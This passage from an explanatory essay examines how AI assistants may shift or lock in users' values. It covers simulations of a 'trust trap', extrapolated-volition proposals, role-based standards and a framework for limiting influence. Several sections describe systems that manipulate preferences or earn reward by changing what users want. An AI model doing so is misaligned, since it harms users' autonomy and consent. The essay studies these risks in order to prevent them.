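Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she adapts to conditions by herself. In the simulations, α and λ were normally 0.1 and *w* was 0.05, which gives a lag of 40 steps. Without the pull the lag would be 20 steps, and with α at 0.5 it would be 120. Keeping α at 0.1 and raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24. A step has no fixed length, so these figures can't be converted into years.

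The gap between the user and the assistant's picture of her is 1/λ, or 10 steps, no matter how strong the pull is. A user who judges her assistant by how well it understands her will therefore see nothing wrong as they both fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The simulations of 1,000 people gave similar results. When the pull was stronger, people ended up further from the best-suited values and took longer to recover after a sudden shift in conditions. Recovery times rose sharply when the pull was above 0.25 and the assistants updated at a rate below 0.1. After one extreme shift, people with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants.

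The lag could also slow change across society if conditions partly follow people's values, as laws follow public opinion. If institutions respond as fast as individuals adapt, the study's equations imply that conditions change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With the normal pull from assistants, the fraction falls to a third.

These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. The best-suited values are right by definition, and the assistant pulls people away from them without any benefit, so when conditions keep changing, the best amount of pull must be zero. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society can also drift towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, and that attachment to past values might then protect people.

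The study is also a poor test of whether an assistant should serve current values. An assistant could carry out Ruth's instructions without trying to move her opinions. Its picture of her would still be 10 steps out of date, but she would be no worse adapted than if she had no assistant. The simulations are better evidence against drawing people back towards what they used to think.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest designing assistants to weaken their pull on a person and update faster when the person's values no longer fit conditions. In their simulations, this freed people whom a constant pull would have trapped. But this requires knowing how far the person's values are from the right ones. In practice, the assistant would have to rely on a substitute measure, and whoever chose that measure would decide which changes in people's values to encourage.

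### Better-informed preferences

Some changes of preference only correct a mistake. Suppose the reader likes a gossip site because she wrongly believes its stories. A system could serve what she would prefer if she knew they were invented. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It covers people who learn new facts or discover what they enjoy, and it might extend to conclusions they would reach by thinking harder. But it doesn't help when someone's values drift, when she deliberately changes them, or when she adapts to an oppressive situation, because her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones.

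Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, goes much further. Under it, an AI would serve what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished they were (quoted in Carroll et al.). Yudkowsky was writing about humanity's collective values, but the same idea can apply to one person.

The result may depend on how someone defines these ideal conditions. The reader might want more serious news if she knew more about politics, but less if she knew how anxious it would make her. Imagining her as more like the person she wishes she were also relies on her present wishes, so it leaves open whether those wishes should count.

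Nobody can check the answer either, because no real person can be put in the ideal conditions. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who developed a similar idea in 1952, said that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. A system also can't work out the answer just by watching what people do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone can't rule out even the absurd possibility that a person consistently chooses what she likes least. The system's designers would have to make assumptions about which of her choices are mistakes. If she objected to what the system did, they could always reply that a wiser version of her would agree with it.

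### Standards for the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their role instead of serving preferences directly. They argue that RLHF already does something like this, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they enjoy it.

The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be that of a good human assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants in every context. A good assistant helps the person make hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and gives weight to the values behind their requests. It also lets those values change without manipulating them, and considers other people's interests.

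Knowing a system's role can supply some of the facts missing from Bob's and Diana's cases. A trainer's job includes nudging clients who don't feel like exercising, but a news feed's role doesn't justify turning a reader into a conspiracy theorist. People can also inspect and criticise a published standard more easily than a reward model fitted to one person.

The standards don't settle the hardest question, which is how to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. An assistant that lets values change but never manipulates them must make this distinction, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to do it. People also disagree about what a role requires. An editor might think a news service should interest its readers in serious subjects, while a reader might find that patronising.

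Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards, rather than have developers impose their own. Negotiation makes the standards more legitimate, but the negotiators will bring their current values. The agreement will have to change as those values change and as new people become old enough to take part.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the claim that systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should regulate this influence instead of hoping to avoid it. In their framework, a system tries to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

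- Inner coherence: it should avoid creating conflict between her short-term wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
- Reflective endorsement: she should approve of the result when she looks back.
- Bounded influence: her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
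- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as asking the reader afterwards, because the framework uses her final preferences to judge whether she approves. Her protection therefore depends mostly on the limit on influence, and the formula for that limit has two problems.

This measure of influence compares a person's expected preferences with and without the system, so it registers no influence if the system is equally likely to raise or lower her interest in politics by three points. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would detect such an influence.

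The formula also adds up the difference at every step, so a one-point change that lasts 50 steps counts as 50 points, while a five-point change that lasts two steps counts as 10. A lasting love of music could therefore use up far more of the allowance than a brief obsession with a conspiracy theory. The separate limit on the size of each change could catch the obsession, but the framework still can't treat a welcome change differently from a harmful one of the same size.

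Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline for designers to choose. They suggest that an educational system might use a human tutor as the baseline, since pupils expect teaching to change them. They also accept that comparing a system with doing nothing is inadequate when someone is already addicted or heading towards violence. They present the framework as a starting point and don't test it on users. The framework usefully separates what the AI chooses to do from how the product presents it, so a company could investigate whether its menus and notifications influence people even when the AI's choices don't.

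### The case for current values

All of these alternatives rely on someone's present judgement about ideal conditions, an assistant's duties or acceptable influence. This is a good reason to give the user's own present values a lot of weight, even if they are no wiser than her later ones and have no better origins.

Ruth's current values are also the only ones anyone can ask her about. She may give a careless answer about the cameras today, but the designers can ask again and she can correct them. They can't interview Ruth at fifty, or an ideally informed Ruth.

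Serving current values also respects consent. Ruth can permit or refuse what a system is about to do. Her approval years later can't count as permission, just as a patient's gratitude doesn't excuse a surgeon who operated without asking.

Finally, serving current values limits manipulation, because the system gets no credit for satisfaction it creates by changing someone's preferences. In the news example, gossip scores 4 when that satisfaction is excluded and 16 when it is included.

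These advantages depend on what "current" means. If the designers use today's preferences to score the rest of Ruth's life, they get initial reward, which locks those preferences in. If they add up whatever she wants at each moment, they get real-time reward, which can favour changing what she wants. In a better version, the system follows her present values when deciding what to do next, including whether it may try to influence her, and must ask her again before later decisions. The assistant would then tell Derek that he will probably dislike being a poet and ask whether he still wants encouragement.

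This doesn't resolve every conflict. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Obeying her would make the earlier instruction useless, but refusing would mean disregarding her current request. They could agree beforehand that she can cancel the rule only after a day's delay, which gives her time to reconsider but still leaves the final decision to her later self.

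Asking about each step can also fail to show the reader how much her tastes are changing overall. She might agree to slightly more gossip every week and, after a year, have tastes she would have rejected at the start.

### Dated records and repeated questions

A dated record would show the reader whether her preferences had changed. If she scored gossip at 2 in January but believes in December that she gave it a 6, the assistant can check the record instead of relying on her memory. The record should include her own words and reasons, kept separate from anything the assistant has inferred about her. It should also show whether the assistant had recently discussed the subject with her, since biased suggestions can shift opinions within minutes. Because reminders may draw people back towards old beliefs, the assistant should ask for her present view before showing her the record.

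A record of a user's values can show that they changed but not whether the change was good. It also creates a risk, because a history of what she valued and what changed her mind would be very useful to anyone who wanted to change it again. She should be able to read and delete the record, and the company shouldn't use it to make the assistant more persuasive.

Repeated questions can reveal changes that a person wouldn't think to mention, and help distinguish a lasting change from a bad day. But asking can itself shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they read about survival rates than when they read about the equivalent death rates. People's apparent preferences can also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options. Keeping the wording the same makes answers easier to compare over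 time, though it doesn't remove any slant in the question.

If a system's reward depends on how people answer questions about their values, it has an incentive to influence the answers, so the questions should come from outside the conversation, ideally from people who don't benefit from the result. Even then, as with Bob, a survey taken after a person's values have changed will only confirm the change, and retraining the system on the answers will strengthen it.

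To find out whether the system caused the change, a company could randomly give some users a version that doesn't adapt to them, and ask both groups the same questions for several months. The difference between the groups' average answers would estimate the effect of personalisation. Comparing averages could miss influence that moves people in opposite directions, so the company should also check whether opinions became more spread out in one group than the other.
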